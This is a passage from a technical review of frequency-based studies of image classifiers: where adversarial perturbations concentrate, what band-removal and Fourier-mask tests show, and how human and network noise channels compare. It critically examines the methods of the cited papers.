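| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | Smallest perturbation that changes the decision | Blocks with equal numbers of frequencies | Nearly uniform |

An almost flat spectrum, perhaps rising modestly towards high frequencies, would fit all four published descriptions. The networks and attacks differed, so the true spectra may differ too, but the descriptions don't imply that they differ much.

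On ImageNet, Krishnamachari and colleagues find a peak at middle frequencies, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues find the greatest sensitivity at low ones. Ring totals may also explain this difference. If power per coefficient falls with frequency, slowly at first and then quickly, the ring total peaks in the middle even though the lowest frequencies have the most power per coefficient.

Both teams cite Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) on low-frequency attacks. Krishnamachari and colleagues report that such attacks did not easily fool standard-trained ImageNet networks but could still fool adversarially trained ones in some settings. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite the same work when they note that high-frequency perturbations need much more energy than low-frequency ones to change a decision. The two statements are compatible. A network can be most sensitive, per coefficient, to low frequencies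 and still resist an attacker limited to them, because the restriction removes most of the gratings the attacker could combine.

### Evidence that the model matters too

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, argue that Maiya and colleagues' account is incomplete and that perturbations depend on the model as well as the dataset. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary images, one on low-pass images, and one adversarially. They then attacked each network with 20-step PGD at a limit of 8/255 and averaged the spectra over 2,000 test images.

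Perturbations against the low-pass network were more concentrated at low frequencies than those against the ordinary one, and on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet their average spectrum showed the square outline of the filter. Adversarial training also shifted the perturbations to lower frequencies. Two networks can therefore have different perturbation spectra on the same test images. But the low-pass network differed from the ordinary one only in its training images, so that result could also support the dataset explanation. The adversarially trained network is better evidence that the training method has an effect. Neither comparison tests the effect of architecture, since all the networks were ResNet-18s.

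Huang and colleagues also tested which frequencies in a finished perturbation lower accuracy most. They filtered the perturbations, added what remained to the original images, and measured accuracy. The high-frequency part lowered accuracy more than a low-frequency part from a filter of the same width on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 result is surprising because Krishnamachari and colleagues found most of the gradient's power at high frequencies on both CIFAR datasets. A flatter gradient spectrum on CIFAR-100 could explain part of the difference, since ring totals exaggerate high frequencies.

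Filtering also changes the size of a perturbation. If a low-pass filter keeps 60 percent of the energy and a high-pass filter keeps 20 percent, the low-frequency part may do more harm simply because it is larger. The test measures how much each part contributes to this attack. Finding which frequencies do the most harm for a given norm would require rescaling both parts to the same norm.

### Perturbations compared with the image's own content

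In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used wavelet packets instead of the Fourier transform. A wavelet packet transform splits a signal into a low-frequency half, labelled a, and a high-frequency half, labelled d, keeps every second sample of each, then splits each half again. Three rounds produce eight bands, each with a three-letter label that starts with the letter from the latest split. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked images in each band and took low similarity as a sign of a strong perturbation.

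After one round, similarity was lower in the high half. After three, it was lowest in the bands daa and dad, followed by ddd. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perturbations are strongest in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. They built an attack that searches in aaa, daa and dad without access to the network's gradients, and report an average success rate of 99 percent.

The cosine similarity between a clean and a perturbed image in a frequency band depends on the perturbation's strength relative to the image content in that band. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with that content and has q times its norm, the similarity is 1/√(1 + q²). A perturbation with equal norm in two bands might have q = 0.1 where the image content is strong and q = 1 where it is weak, giving similarities of 0.995 and 0.71. Natural images have little high-frequency content, so an evenly spread perturbation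 looks high-frequency on this measure, as it does in Yin and colleagues' comparison with natural images.

The band labels are also misleading. Keeping every second sample of a high-pass signal causes aliasing, which reverses the order of its frequencies, so its finest patterns become its coarsest. When that signal is split again, the "low" half holds the highest frequencies of the original image. Zhang and colleagues' equations contain no step that puts the bands back in order. With ideal filters, daa runs from 1/8 to 1/4 of the highest frequency along one axis, dad from 3/4 to 7/8, and ddd, which they call the highest band, from 5/8 to 3/4. If they used this standard ordering, the two bands with the lowest similarity lie near opposite ends of the spectrum, and "high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands" describes only daa.

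Zhang and colleagues also propose a visibility index, because a small patch can be much easier to see than a change of equal ℓ2 norm spread over the whole image. The index is 1,000 times the ℓ2 norm divided by the number of changed points. It gives the patch a higher score, as intended, but it ignores frequency. A coarse and a fine grating that have the same norm and change every pixel get the same score, even if people see one much more easily than the other. The index also falls as a perturbation spreads over more pixels, even when each pixel changes by the same amount. If n points each change by c, the norm is c√n and the index is proportional to c/√n, so the same change would score a seventh as much on a 224×224 image as on a 32×32 one. An attacker could also lower a patch's score by making invisibly small changes to pixels outside it.

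### Convolutional networks and transformers

Studies have reached different conclusions on whether transformers resist adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee suspect that the usual attacks bias the comparison. Earlier work found that convolutional networks rely more on high frequencies and transformers more on low ones. If attacks on pixel values mainly alter high frequencies, these attacks would exploit the weaknesses of convolutional networks more easily.

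Kim and colleagues therefore built three versions of one attack. The first changes pixel values, the second scales the magnitude of each Fourier coefficient, and the third changes each coefficient's phase. All three try to raise the model's loss while keeping the ℓ2 distance from the original image small. They tested the attacks on two ResNets and several transformers, including ViT and Swin, using eight different weightings of these two goals.

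They report the strength of each attack as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, with higher values for fainter perturbations. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square change is 10^(−PSNR/20), which is about 2.6/255 at 40 decibels and 0.8/255 at 50. For images of the same size, PSNR is therefore the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation on a logarithmic scale.

The most effective attack changed pixels for the ResNets and phases for the ViTs and Swin. When attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in the size or phase of Fourier coefficients. For faint perturbations, above about 45 to 50 decibels, the ViTs and another transformer, DeiT-S, were about as robust as the ResNets to the two Fourier attacks. Like the ResNets, DeiT-S was most vulnerable to pixel changes. It had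 learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, and a version trained without that imitation was more vulnerable to phase changes.

The phase attack uses a different budget. Rotating a Fourier coefficient of amplitude M by a small angle Δ changes it by about MΔ, so equal rotations at all frequencies produce a perturbation with the image's own 1/f spectrum. An optimiser that adjusts angles therefore starts with large changes at low frequencies and tiny ones at high frequencies. This resembles the budget proportional to image amplitude and fits Kim and colleagues' conclusion that transformers are especially vulnerable to phase perturbations at low frequencies.

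However, a pixel attack could in principle produce every image that a phase attack produces, with the same PSNR, so an ideal pixel attack would always be at least as strong. The phase attack's advantage against transformers means that the pixel attack failed to find the most damaging perturbations, and tests with pixel attacks alone made those transformers look more robust than they were.

This may also explain why Krishnamachari and colleagues found a ViT's gradient concentrated at middle and high frequencies. The gradient describes only very small changes to the original image, and a pixel attack that starts by following it may end at a less efficient perturbation than one that starts with coarse changes.

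## Tests that remove frequencies from the image

Removing a band of frequencies from an image and classifying it again shows whether the model's original classification depended on that band. Gradients and added gratings instead show how the model responds to a change that was not in the photograph. The result of a removal test depends heavily on whether the model's training included filtered images. It also depends on the filter, which changes the image's contrast and can add patterns that were not in the original.

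### Making the filtered images

Researchers make low-pass, high-pass, band-pass and band-stop test sets by applying the corresponding filter to every test image. A band-stop filter removes one band of frequencies and keeps the rest. A high-pass filter removes the image's average brightness, which makes roughly half the pixel values negative, so average brightness needs separate treatment.

The shape of the filter can matter as much as its cut-off. Yin and colleagues use a square high-pass filter centred on the frequency of the finest diagonal grating, so the filter keeps a coefficient only if both its horizontal and its vertical frequency are high. It removes exactly vertical and exactly horizontal stripes, however fine they are, because one of their two frequencies is zero. If a low-pass and a high-pass square are each half as wide as the spectrum, each keeps a quarter of the coefficients,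 and the remaining half appear in neither image.

Yin and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 images passed through a high-pass filter of width 31, on a spectrum 32 cells wide. By their definition, this filter removes one row and one column of the spectrum, which hold the average brightness and the exactly horizontal and vertical gratings. It lets through diagonal gratings as coarse as 1.4 cycles per image.

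Subtracting a strongly blurred copy of an image from a slightly blurred one gives a band-pass filter without sharp edges. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, made two band-pass test sets this way from 224-pixel images. If the two Gaussian blurs have standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂ pixels, the filter multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by

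$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_1^2f^2/N^2}-e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_2^2f^2/N^2}$$

With blurs of 1 and 2 pixels, this factor peaks near 34 cycles per image and stays above half its peak from about 16 to 60. With blurs of 4 and 8 pixels, it peaks near 9 cycles and stays above half its peak from 4 to 15. Each band is almost two octaves wide, and the higher one passes little of the top octave, from 56 to 112 cycles.

### Filtering at test time or during training

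Researchers use the same filtered images in two kinds of experiment, which answer different questions. A complete design has four combinations of training and test images.

| | Tested on ordinary images | Tested on filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary images | Normal accuracy | How much the model relies on the missing frequencies |
| Trained on filtered images | Whether the learned features carry over to complete images | How much usable information the remaining frequencies hold |

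Yin and colleagues both trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered images, which puts their experiment in the bottom right cell. Accuracy was above 30 percent on low-pass images and about 50 percent on high-pass ones. They had to rescale the high-pass images to unit variance before readers could see anything in them. The 50 percent is a lower limit on the information in fine detail, because a better network might extract more and the square filter had already removed all exactly horizontal and vertical stripes.

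An ordinary network may still not use this information. An object usually leaves evidence at many frequencies, and a network trained on complete images can reach high accuracy from only some of it. Yin and colleagues call it "not so surprising" that models use such features, but testing whether an ordinary network uses them would require giving it the high-pass images.

An early study by Jo and Bengio (2017) varied the filtering of both training and test images. *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Abello, Hirata and Wang, 2021) reports that Jo and Bengio's networks did well on unfiltered images when trained on low-pass ones, but much worse on low-pass images when trained on unfiltered ones. The networks could therefore do without the high frequencies but relied on them when they were available in training. Jo and Bengio chose mild filters, so that people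 would still see the filtered images as similar to the originals.

With a stronger filter, features learned from filtered images no longer carry over to sharp ones. Yoshihara and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 classes. One version saw only images blurred by 4 pixels, which halves the amplitude at about 10 cycles per image. It did well only on images with the same or similar blur, and a version trained on 1,000 classes barely recognised sharp images. Sharp images contain everything in the blurred ones, so missing information cannot explain this failure. Training on a mixture of blurred and sharp images gave good accuracy, close to that of people, over a wide range of blur. Starting with blurred images and gradually sharpening them helped very little.

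Another of their experiments suggests that a network can treat the absence of fine detail as evidence about the class. They trained a network on sharp images of all 16 classes but blurred images of only eight. Accuracy on blurred images was 87 percent for those eight classes and 5 percent for the others, below the 6.25 percent expected from guessing. Withholding the sharp images of eight classes gave 90 and 3 percent. Only eight classes had appeared blurred in training, so the network probably learned to choose among those eight whenever an image was blurred.

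### Removing one band at a time

Abello and colleagues trained three families of convolutional network on ordinary images and removed one frequency band at a time at test. They wanted the bands to contain equal amounts of information, and used energy as a stand-in, which they define as the amplitude of a Fourier coefficient rather than the squared amplitude. They used ten bands for 160-pixel images and five for 32-pixel images, each with the same total amplitude averaged over the test set.

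Dividing the spectrum into bands of equal total amplitude gives quite different bands from dividing it by power. On an image with a 1/f spectrum, a thin ring of width df contains about 2πf·df coefficients of amplitude k/f. Its total amplitude is 2πk·df, which doesn't depend on f, so bands of equal amplitude have equal widths in cycles per image. On an ideal 1/f image of 160 pixels, the first of the ten bands would span more than three octaves, from 1 to about 12 cycles. It would hold a little over half the image's power, excluding average brightness, and the last band would hold about 2 percent.

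Removing the third or fourth of the five bands did the most damage on CIFAR-10, and removing the second or third did the most on SVHN's house numbers. The lower bands generally mattered more on nine groups of animal classes from ImageNet and on a collection of faces. Architecture changed the size of the effect but barely changed the shape of the curve, and depth made little difference. Abello and colleagues conclude that which frequencies matter most may depend more on the data than on the model, and note that image size has a significant effect.

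Part of the difference between datasets may come from how the bands are numbered. On ideal 1/f images, the third CIFAR-10 band would cover roughly 10 to 14 cycles per image, and the first two ImageNet bands would together reach about 23. A middle band in CIFAR-10 can therefore cover the same frequencies as a low band in ImageNet.

Abello and colleagues also divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared pixel change that the removal caused. This ratio was highest at middle to high frequencies on every dataset, which they take as some evidence of a frequency bias. By Parseval's theorem, the squared change is the power of the removed band. On an ideal 1/f image, the first of the ten bands would have about 12 times the power of the fifth, so a loss of 60 percentage points from removing the first would give the same ratio as a loss of 5 points from removing the fifth. Accuracy also cannot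 fall below chance, which limits the ratio for the strongest bands. A high ratio shows that an attacker can do more damage per unit of energy in a band, but that band may matter little to normal recognition.

Natural images have about equal energy in each octave, so octave bands hold roughly equal shares of it. If the range from 1 to 112 cycles per image were instead split into four bands of equal width, the lowest would hold about 71 percent of the energy and the highest about 6 percent. Linear bands therefore combine almost all coarse structure in one measurement and divide fine detail among several, while octave bands divide the coarse structure and combine the fine detail.

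*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) used seven octave bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. The researchers took infrared images of sections of prostate tissue at ten wavelengths, then stained the same sections with the dyes that pathologists use and took colour images of them. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each kind of image to classify whether a 256-pixel tile contained a tumour. Accuracy on new patients was 83.9 percent for stained tissue and 76.4 percent for infrared.

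They measured the effect of each removal with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output probabilities before and after filtering. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the divergence is

$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P_c\log\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q_c\log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}$$

The divergence between a model's predicted probabilities for the original and filtered images is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It can detect effects that accuracy misses, such as a fall in the probability of a tumour from 99 to 60 percent, which doesn't change the predicted class. But it increases whether filtering corrects a mistake or causes one.

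Frequencies above 56 cycles per image produced 51 percent of the total response for stained tissue, while frequencies below 3.5 cycles produced more than 70 percent for infrared images. These are shares of each network's total, so they don't show which network changed more at a given frequency. Removing a band with more energy also changes more of the picture, and the two kinds of image may have different amounts of energy in each band.

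A second experiment supports the finding that the infrared network hardly responded to the loss of fine structure. Oh and colleagues shrank the images, enlarged them to their original size, and trained new networks on them. Accuracy on stained tissue fell steadily as detail disappeared, by more than 20 percent when each tile was reduced to a single average colour. Accuracy on infrared images fell by less than 0.5 percent even when only the tile's average spectrum remained. The infrared networks trained on full-resolution images and on averages agreed on 84 percent of predictions.

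### Searching for the frequencies that a network needs

Instead of fixing the bands in advance, researchers can search for a small set of frequencies that preserves a network's output. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, place a mask M between the image and a trained network. The mask multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a number, and an optimiser adjusts these numbers while the network stays fixed. It minimises

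$$\sum_x e^{[L(x_M,y)-L(x,y)]^2}+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1$$

where x is an image with label y, x_M is its masked version, and L is the network's loss. The first term penalises any change in the loss. The second adds up the absolute values in the mask and pushes most of them towards zero.

Karantzas and colleagues used a VGG11 network and 6,644 greyscale images from five ImageNet classes. When they used one mask for the whole validation set, adversarial training shifted the mask towards low frequencies, by different amounts in different directions. Training on images of varying scale also shifted it towards low frequencies, but training on rotated images shifted it towards high frequencies.

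They then learned a separate mask for each correctly classified image. The masks kept very few frequencies, and the masked images looked like textures to people, who could not recognise the objects in them, yet the network performed as well as before. The complementary images, which kept only the frequencies the mask had discarded, looked normal to people but lowered the network's performance by about 45 percent. The network had classified all the originals correctly, so this drop means it still recognised more than half of them without the frequencies that were supposed to be essential.

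A mask for a single image may also reveal that image's class to the network. The optimiser is given the correct label and can adjust a number for every coefficient, and the published objective doesn't limit those numbers to the range from 0 to 1. So it could create a pattern that the network assigns to the right class even if the network normally uses other frequencies. Consistent with this, a linear classifier could tell the five classes apart from the masks alone, and applying an image's mask to its adversarially perturbed version restored the network's original performance. Applying the mask to images of other classes would show whether the mask itself carries the class.

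In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind with a separate set of frequencies for each class. To choose a class's set, they removed each frequency in turn from the class's images and kept the 5 percent whose removal raised the loss most. They then filtered images from all ten classes in a small version of ImageNet, leaving only the frequencies in that set. If the network recognises the filtered images of the chosen class and also assigns many filtered images of other classes to it, they call the set a frequency shortcut.

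| Network | Class used to choose the frequencies | Images of that class recognised | Other images assigned to that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Wagon | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | Siamese cat | 80% | 4% |
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18, stylised training images | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |
| ResNet-50 | Airliner | 54% | 22% |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 70% | 42% |

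The last column shows why accuracy on one class is not enough. The ResNet-18 trained on stylised images recognised 98 percent of the Siamese cats, but it also labelled more than half of the other images "Siamese cat". The ordinary ResNet-18 mislabelled only 4 percent of the other images this way, so for that network the selected frequencies distinguished Siamese cats from other objects quite well. Shortcuts found for one network can also affect another. When Wang and colleagues applied the frequencies chosen for the stylised-image ResNet-18 to a Vision Transformer, the transformer recognised 92 percent of container ships but also labelled 25 percent of other images "container ship".

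A high rate of false assignments does not prove that the selected frequencies indicate a class, because a network may give the same default answer to any badly degraded image. Filtering the images with a random 5 percent of frequencies, or with the sets chosen for other classes, would show how often this happens.

In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets of artificial images, class C1 contained only the lower three of four frequency bands and class C2 contained all four. Removing the two middle bands raised accuracy on C2 by just one percentage point, which they interpret as reliance on a shortcut. But accuracy on C1 fell by 47 points, and most of the misclassified C1 images were labelled C2. At least part of the apparent robustness of C2 could therefore come from a tendency to label images C2.

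Ranking frequencies one at a time can also miss redundant evidence. If a model can recognise a zebra from either of two frequencies, removing just one has little effect, so both get a low rank even though removing them together would cause an error.

### Side effects of filtering

A filter with a sharp cut-off produces ripples beside edges, an effect called ringing. At a step in brightness, a low-pass filter of this kind overshoots on each side by about 9 percent of the step's height. With a cut-off at 16 cycles on a 224-pixel image, the ripples are about 14 pixels apart and can look like faint stripes around an object. A network may respond to these stripes as well as to the missing detail. If the overshoot goes beyond black or white, clipping the pixel values puts back some of the frequencies that the filter removed. A gradual filter avoids the ripples but lets through more of the frequencies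 just beyond the cut-off.

Filtering also lowers contrast. In an ideal 1/f image 224 pixels wide, a band one octave wide has about 36 percent of the original's contrast. Without rescaling, the band-pass images that Yoshihara and colleagues used would have about a fifth, because their filter passes at most 47 percent of the amplitude at any frequency. Low contrast could cause errors even if the band contained plenty of information. Testing the complete image at the same reduced contrast would show how much of the loss in accuracy low contrast explains.

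Yoshihara and colleagues collected 6,817 answers from 170 people online who viewed original, blurred and band-pass images. People recognised the band-pass images more often than the networks did, especially in the higher band. Training the networks on a mixture of blurred and sharp images helped at lower frequencies but had little effect in the higher band. A version of AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet did much better on the band-pass images, so the architecture can learn to recognise them. But the band-pass images were unfamiliar to most of the networks, and people may cope better with low contrast, so the gap in recognition doesn't show which frequencies people and networks use in ordinary pictures.

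Restoring a band to normal contrast doesn't solve the problem, because an octave would need to be about 2.8 times as strong as it is in the photograph. The experiment would then test whether the network can recognise an object from an amplified band, not whether it uses the band at its natural strength.

Some networks apply this rescaling automatically. Abello and colleagues normalised each image by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation before passing it to the network. If they did so after filtering, removing the first of ten bands from an ideal 1/f image would make the remaining frequencies about 1.5 times as strong, while removing the last band would change the rest by only about 1 percent. Their low-band results could therefore reflect both the loss of coarse structure and the amplification of fine structure. To avoid this, Oh and colleagues standardised their images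 before removing frequencies.

Shrinking an image removes high frequencies before the experiment starts. A photograph 2,000 pixels wide can contain up to 1,000 cycles across its width, but at 224 pixels it can hold at most 112. "High frequency" in the test therefore refers to the finest detail that survived, much of which may be coarse in the original. Cropping changes the number of cycles per image. A texture with 32 cycles across a 256-pixel image has only 28 across the central 224 pixels. To keep the cut-off accurate, researchers need to filter after all resizing and cropping, or convert the cut-off to match the image size the network receives.

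### Reading a band's energy from a network's features

A network's features may contain information about a frequency band even if that information doesn't affect its answer. Kitessa and Zhao measured how well linear formulas could predict each band's share of an image's energy from the features of two CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, and of DINOv2. They divided the spectrum into 12 bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, fitted the formulas on 8,000 images and tested them on another 2,000.

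The average correlation between predicted and actual shares on ImageNet was 0.26 to 0.38 after the first layer, 0.71 to 0.76 in the middle of the network, and 0.51 to 0.56 at the output. Band energy was therefore easiest to predict from the middle layers. These correlations do not show that removing the band would change a later decision, and Kitessa and Zhao describe their analysis as observational. For example, high-frequency energy could be predictable from a network that recognises grass because photographs of grass contain a lot of fine detail.

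The lowest band may partly measure brightness. Kitessa and Zhao fade each image towards its borders before the Fourier transform. Reinhard and colleagues subtracted the mean before fading, but the steps Kitessa and Zhao describe don't include this. Fading a uniform grey image creates coefficients at one cycle per image, horizontally, vertically and diagonally, and all of them fall in the lowest band. For an image with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, these coefficients would have roughly three times the energy of all the image's real variation. Each band's share is a fraction of the total, so this would affect the other bands' shares too. Subtracting the mean before fading would remove the problem.

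### Removing a band compared with adding noise to it

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* adds a removal test to its band-noise test of two InternVL3 models. The removal test weakens one frequency band at a time in photographs from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Both tests were designed to keep the root-mean-square pixel error constant across bands. In both, the models lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where they detected faint patterns best, but noise reduced accuracy more than removal did.

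The removal test's calibration may explain some of that difference. The study matches the reduction in image variance and assumes that this also matches the pixel error. Suppose a filter multiplies the amplitude in a band by a. If the band's original energy is E, the lost energy D and the squared pixel error are

$$D=(1-a^2)E,\qquad (1-a)^2E=D\,\frac{1-a}{1+a}$$

The squared error equals the lost energy, D, only when the band is removed completely (a = 0). If the filter removes half the band's energy, a is 0.71 and the squared error is only 17 percent of D. Noise with energy D has a squared error of D, so its root-mean-square error would be about 2.4 times as large. If the calibration matched lost energy to noise energy, the noise tests changed the pixels more, which is consistent with the remark in the study that the noisy images looked more altered. Calibrating both tests on pixel error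 would make the comparison fair.

Adding noise to an image could do more damage than completely removing a frequency band, even when the noise has the same energy as the band. If lost information were the only problem, removal should be at least as harmful, because the noisy image still contains the original signal. Any extra damage from the noise must come from how the network processes the false content.

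One likely cause is the step that sets negative values to zero. If a unit responds to fine stripes and its input is zero without them, removing the stripes makes its output zero, and the model can still identify the object from other frequencies. Noise makes the input vary around zero with standard deviation s. Setting the negative values to zero raises the average output to about 0.4s, so averaging over the whole image no longer cancels the noise, and later layers receive what looks like evidence of stripes everywhere.

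Training data may add to the difference. Fine detail is often missing from training images because of smooth skies, blurred backgrounds and slightly poor focus, while strong fine noise is rare in most collections. A network can therefore learn to do without a band but never learn to ignore false patterns in it. Yoshihara and colleagues trained a network only on blurred images, and it failed when given images with real fine detail.

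The natural spectrum exaggerates the difference further when the changes are not matched in size. At 56 cycles, deleting an ideal photograph's own component changes the image about an eightieth as much, in ℓ2 norm, as adding one of Yin and colleagues' ImageNet gratings. A network equally sensitive to both changes per unit of norm could therefore appear unaffected by the removal and badly affected by the addition.

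## Noise in one frequency band: comparing people with networks

Researchers cannot measure gradients in people, and a complete heat map needs far more trials than a person would complete. But both people and networks can try to recognise pictures with noise in one frequency band. Critical band masking uses such pictures to find the threshold for each band, which is the amount of noise that spoils recognition. The largest comparison so far reported that the range of frequencies in which noise disturbs recognition is two to four times as wide for networks as for people. Networks do fail in bands where people cope, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the width from the thresholds.

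### From tones to letters and photographs

Harvey Fletcher, a physicist who studied hearing, described the method in 1940. A listener tries to hear a tone while noise plays. Noise close to the tone in frequency makes the tone harder to hear, and noise further away has little effect, as if the ear had a filter that admits only nearby frequencies. Varying the frequencies in the noise and noting which ones make the tone harder to hear gives the width of that filter.

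Solomon and Pelli (1994) applied the same logic to letters covered in filtered visual noise and found that people identify letters through a single narrow filter. Vision scientists call such a filter a channel (unrelated to the colour channels of an image). Majaj and colleagues (2002) found the same filter across alphabets, fonts, sizes and kinds of noise, with a width of 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves. Experiments on detecting gratings had given similar widths, between 1 and 2 octaves.

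One might expect people to use a wider range of frequencies for photographs than for letters, because photographs contain coarse and fine features of many sizes, while letters are fairly uniform. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested this on people and gave networks the same task.

### Fourteen people and 76 networks

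The experiment had five steps.

1. They took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, clock and truck. They cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels, made them grey, and cut their contrast to 20 percent, so that strong noise would hardly ever push a pixel beyond black or white.
2. They added Gaussian noise filtered into one of seven octave-wide bands, with nominal centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With the noise-free pictures, this made 29 conditions.
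3. Each observer chose one of the 16 categories for every picture. The people did this online, with unlimited time, after 50 practice trials with feedback. For each network, Subramanian and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within a category and took the category with the highest average.
4. For each band, they found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50 percent.
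5. They converted these thresholds to a scale from 0 to 4 and fitted a Gaussian curve to them. This curve is the observer's channel, and its width is the distance in octaves between the two points at half its height.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, centred at 39.6 cycles per image. Every network had a wider channel, from 2.30 octaves for a Vision Transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The set included convolutional networks, transformers, and networks trained with and without labels.

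Subramanian and colleagues also compared copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the size of the perturbations used in their adversarial training. They report that the networks trained with larger perturbations had wider channels, and so differed more from people.

All the noise is strong compared with the pictures. If an ideal 1/f photograph has a standard deviation of 0.2 at full contrast, each octave of the reduced-contrast picture has a standard deviation of about 0.014. The weakest noise is then 1.4 times as strong as the picture's content in the same octave, and the strongest is 11 times as strong. The test therefore measures tolerance of plainly visible interference and provides little evidence about faint perturbations.

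Each network was tested on only about 35 pictures per condition, which gives a standard error of more than 8 percentage points near the threshold. Fatigue doesn't limit how many pictures a network can be tested on, so a larger set would have reduced this error with little extra effort. The human average is more precise because it combines results from 14 people.

### How the threshold scale affects the width

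In the last step, the score drops by one each time the threshold doubles, so thresholds of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 score 4, 3, 2 and 1. A band scores 0 if accuracy stayed above 50 percent even at the strongest noise, whether the true threshold was 0.17 or 10. On this scale, a curve's width at half its height depends on the observer's overall sensitivity as well as on how that sensitivity varies with frequency.

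An invented example makes the effect easy to calculate. Let an observer's score be P − x², where x is the distance from the centre in octaves and negative values count as 0. The number P sets the overall sensitivity. The score falls to half its peak where x² = P/2, so the width at half height is

$$2\sqrt{P/2}=\sqrt{2P}$$

This is 1.4 octaves for P = 1 and 2.8 octaves for P = 4. But each point on the scale stands for a halving of the threshold, so sensitivity in ordinary units is proportional to 2 to the power P − x². For any P, it falls to half its peak where x² = 1, so the width is 2 octaves for both observers. The observer with P = 4 is eight times as sensitive at the centre and has the same relative tuning, but its channel would appear twice as wide. Fitting a Gaussian does not remove the problem, because the P = 4 curve is the P = 1 curve stretched to four times the height and twice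 the width. A Gaussian fitted to closely spaced points would also double in width.

The published fits allow a rough estimate of how much this matters for a real network. In the bands at 28 and 56 cycles per image, ResNet-50's fitted curve scores about 3.4 and the human curve about 2. This difference of 1.4 points means that ResNet-50 failed at less than half the noise that people could tolerate. If we lower its score by 1.4 points in every band, which amounts to reducing its sensitivity by the same factor everywhere, it scores about 2 at 28 and 56 cycles, 1 at 14 and 112, and 0 elsewhere. A Gaussian curve through those scores is a little under 3 octaves wide, compared with 4.0 for the original. Overall sensitivity therefore accounts for part of ResNet-50's width, but even the adjusted network has more trouble at 14 and 112 cycles than people do.

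The human width is uncertain for a different reason. The fitted human curve is close to 0 in five of the seven bands, which implies that people reached the 50 percent threshold only at 28 and 56 cycles. Two non-zero scores are too few to determine both the height and the width of a curve. For example, a curve 0.7 octaves wide with a height of 8 and one 1.2 octaves wide with a height of 3.3 both pass within 0.06 points of all seven scores.

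Subramanian and colleagues report in their supplement that the average width was 1.43 ± 0.54 octaves when they fitted each person's data separately. In the main comparison, they used the width of 1.00 octave from the averaged data.

The supplement also describes setting the threshold at half of an observer's own noise-free accuracy instead of at a fixed 50 percent, which gave very similar channels for the networks tested. This adjusts for differences in noise-free accuracy, which matter because a network that starts at 60 percent needs less noise to reach 50 percent than one that starts at 90. Differences in overall sensitivity to noise remain, because the new thresholds still go onto the same scale of doublings with the same limit at 0.16. In the invented example, both observers could have perfect noise-free accuracy and their widths would still differ by a factor of two.

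Some of the supplement's numbers do not match the main text. The widths of the fitted curves, calculated as 2.355 times the standard deviations listed in the supplement, range from 2.3 octaves for Noisy Student, a large convolutional network, to 8.9 for SqueezeNet, a small one. The main text reports the minimum width, 2.30, for a Vision Transformer whose calculated width is 3.5. It reports the maximum, 5.98, for an adversarially trained network, but the supplement lists that network among those that could not be tested because they scored below 50 percent without any noise. Six quite different networks, including ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, have identical fits, probably because the thresholds could take only five values.

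The widening under adversarial training is less regular in these fits than in the main text. In order from no adversarial training to a perturbation limit of 0.25, the widths are 4.5, 4.6, 3.9, 3.9, 4.9 and 6.4 octaves. The overall rise may be real, but adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and a less accurate network falls to a fixed 50 percent threshold with less noise in every band.

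### Equal noise in every octave

The choice to give every octave equal noise energy doesn't affect how a person and a network compare in any single band, but it does affect where each channel's centre falls, especially for wide channels.

White noise doubles in norm from one octave to the next. When scores are measured in units of that budget, they rise by one extra point per octave. A channel of the form P − x² then becomes P − x² + x, and its peak moves up by half an octave. A channel twice as wide, P − x²/4, becomes P − x²/4 + x, and its peak moves up by two octaves. Two observers with the same centre frequency under one budget can therefore have centres one and a half octaves apart under the other. The width of each parabola at a fixed drop below its peak stays the same, so this width is a safer basis for comparison than centre frequency.

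### A second estimate of the human channel

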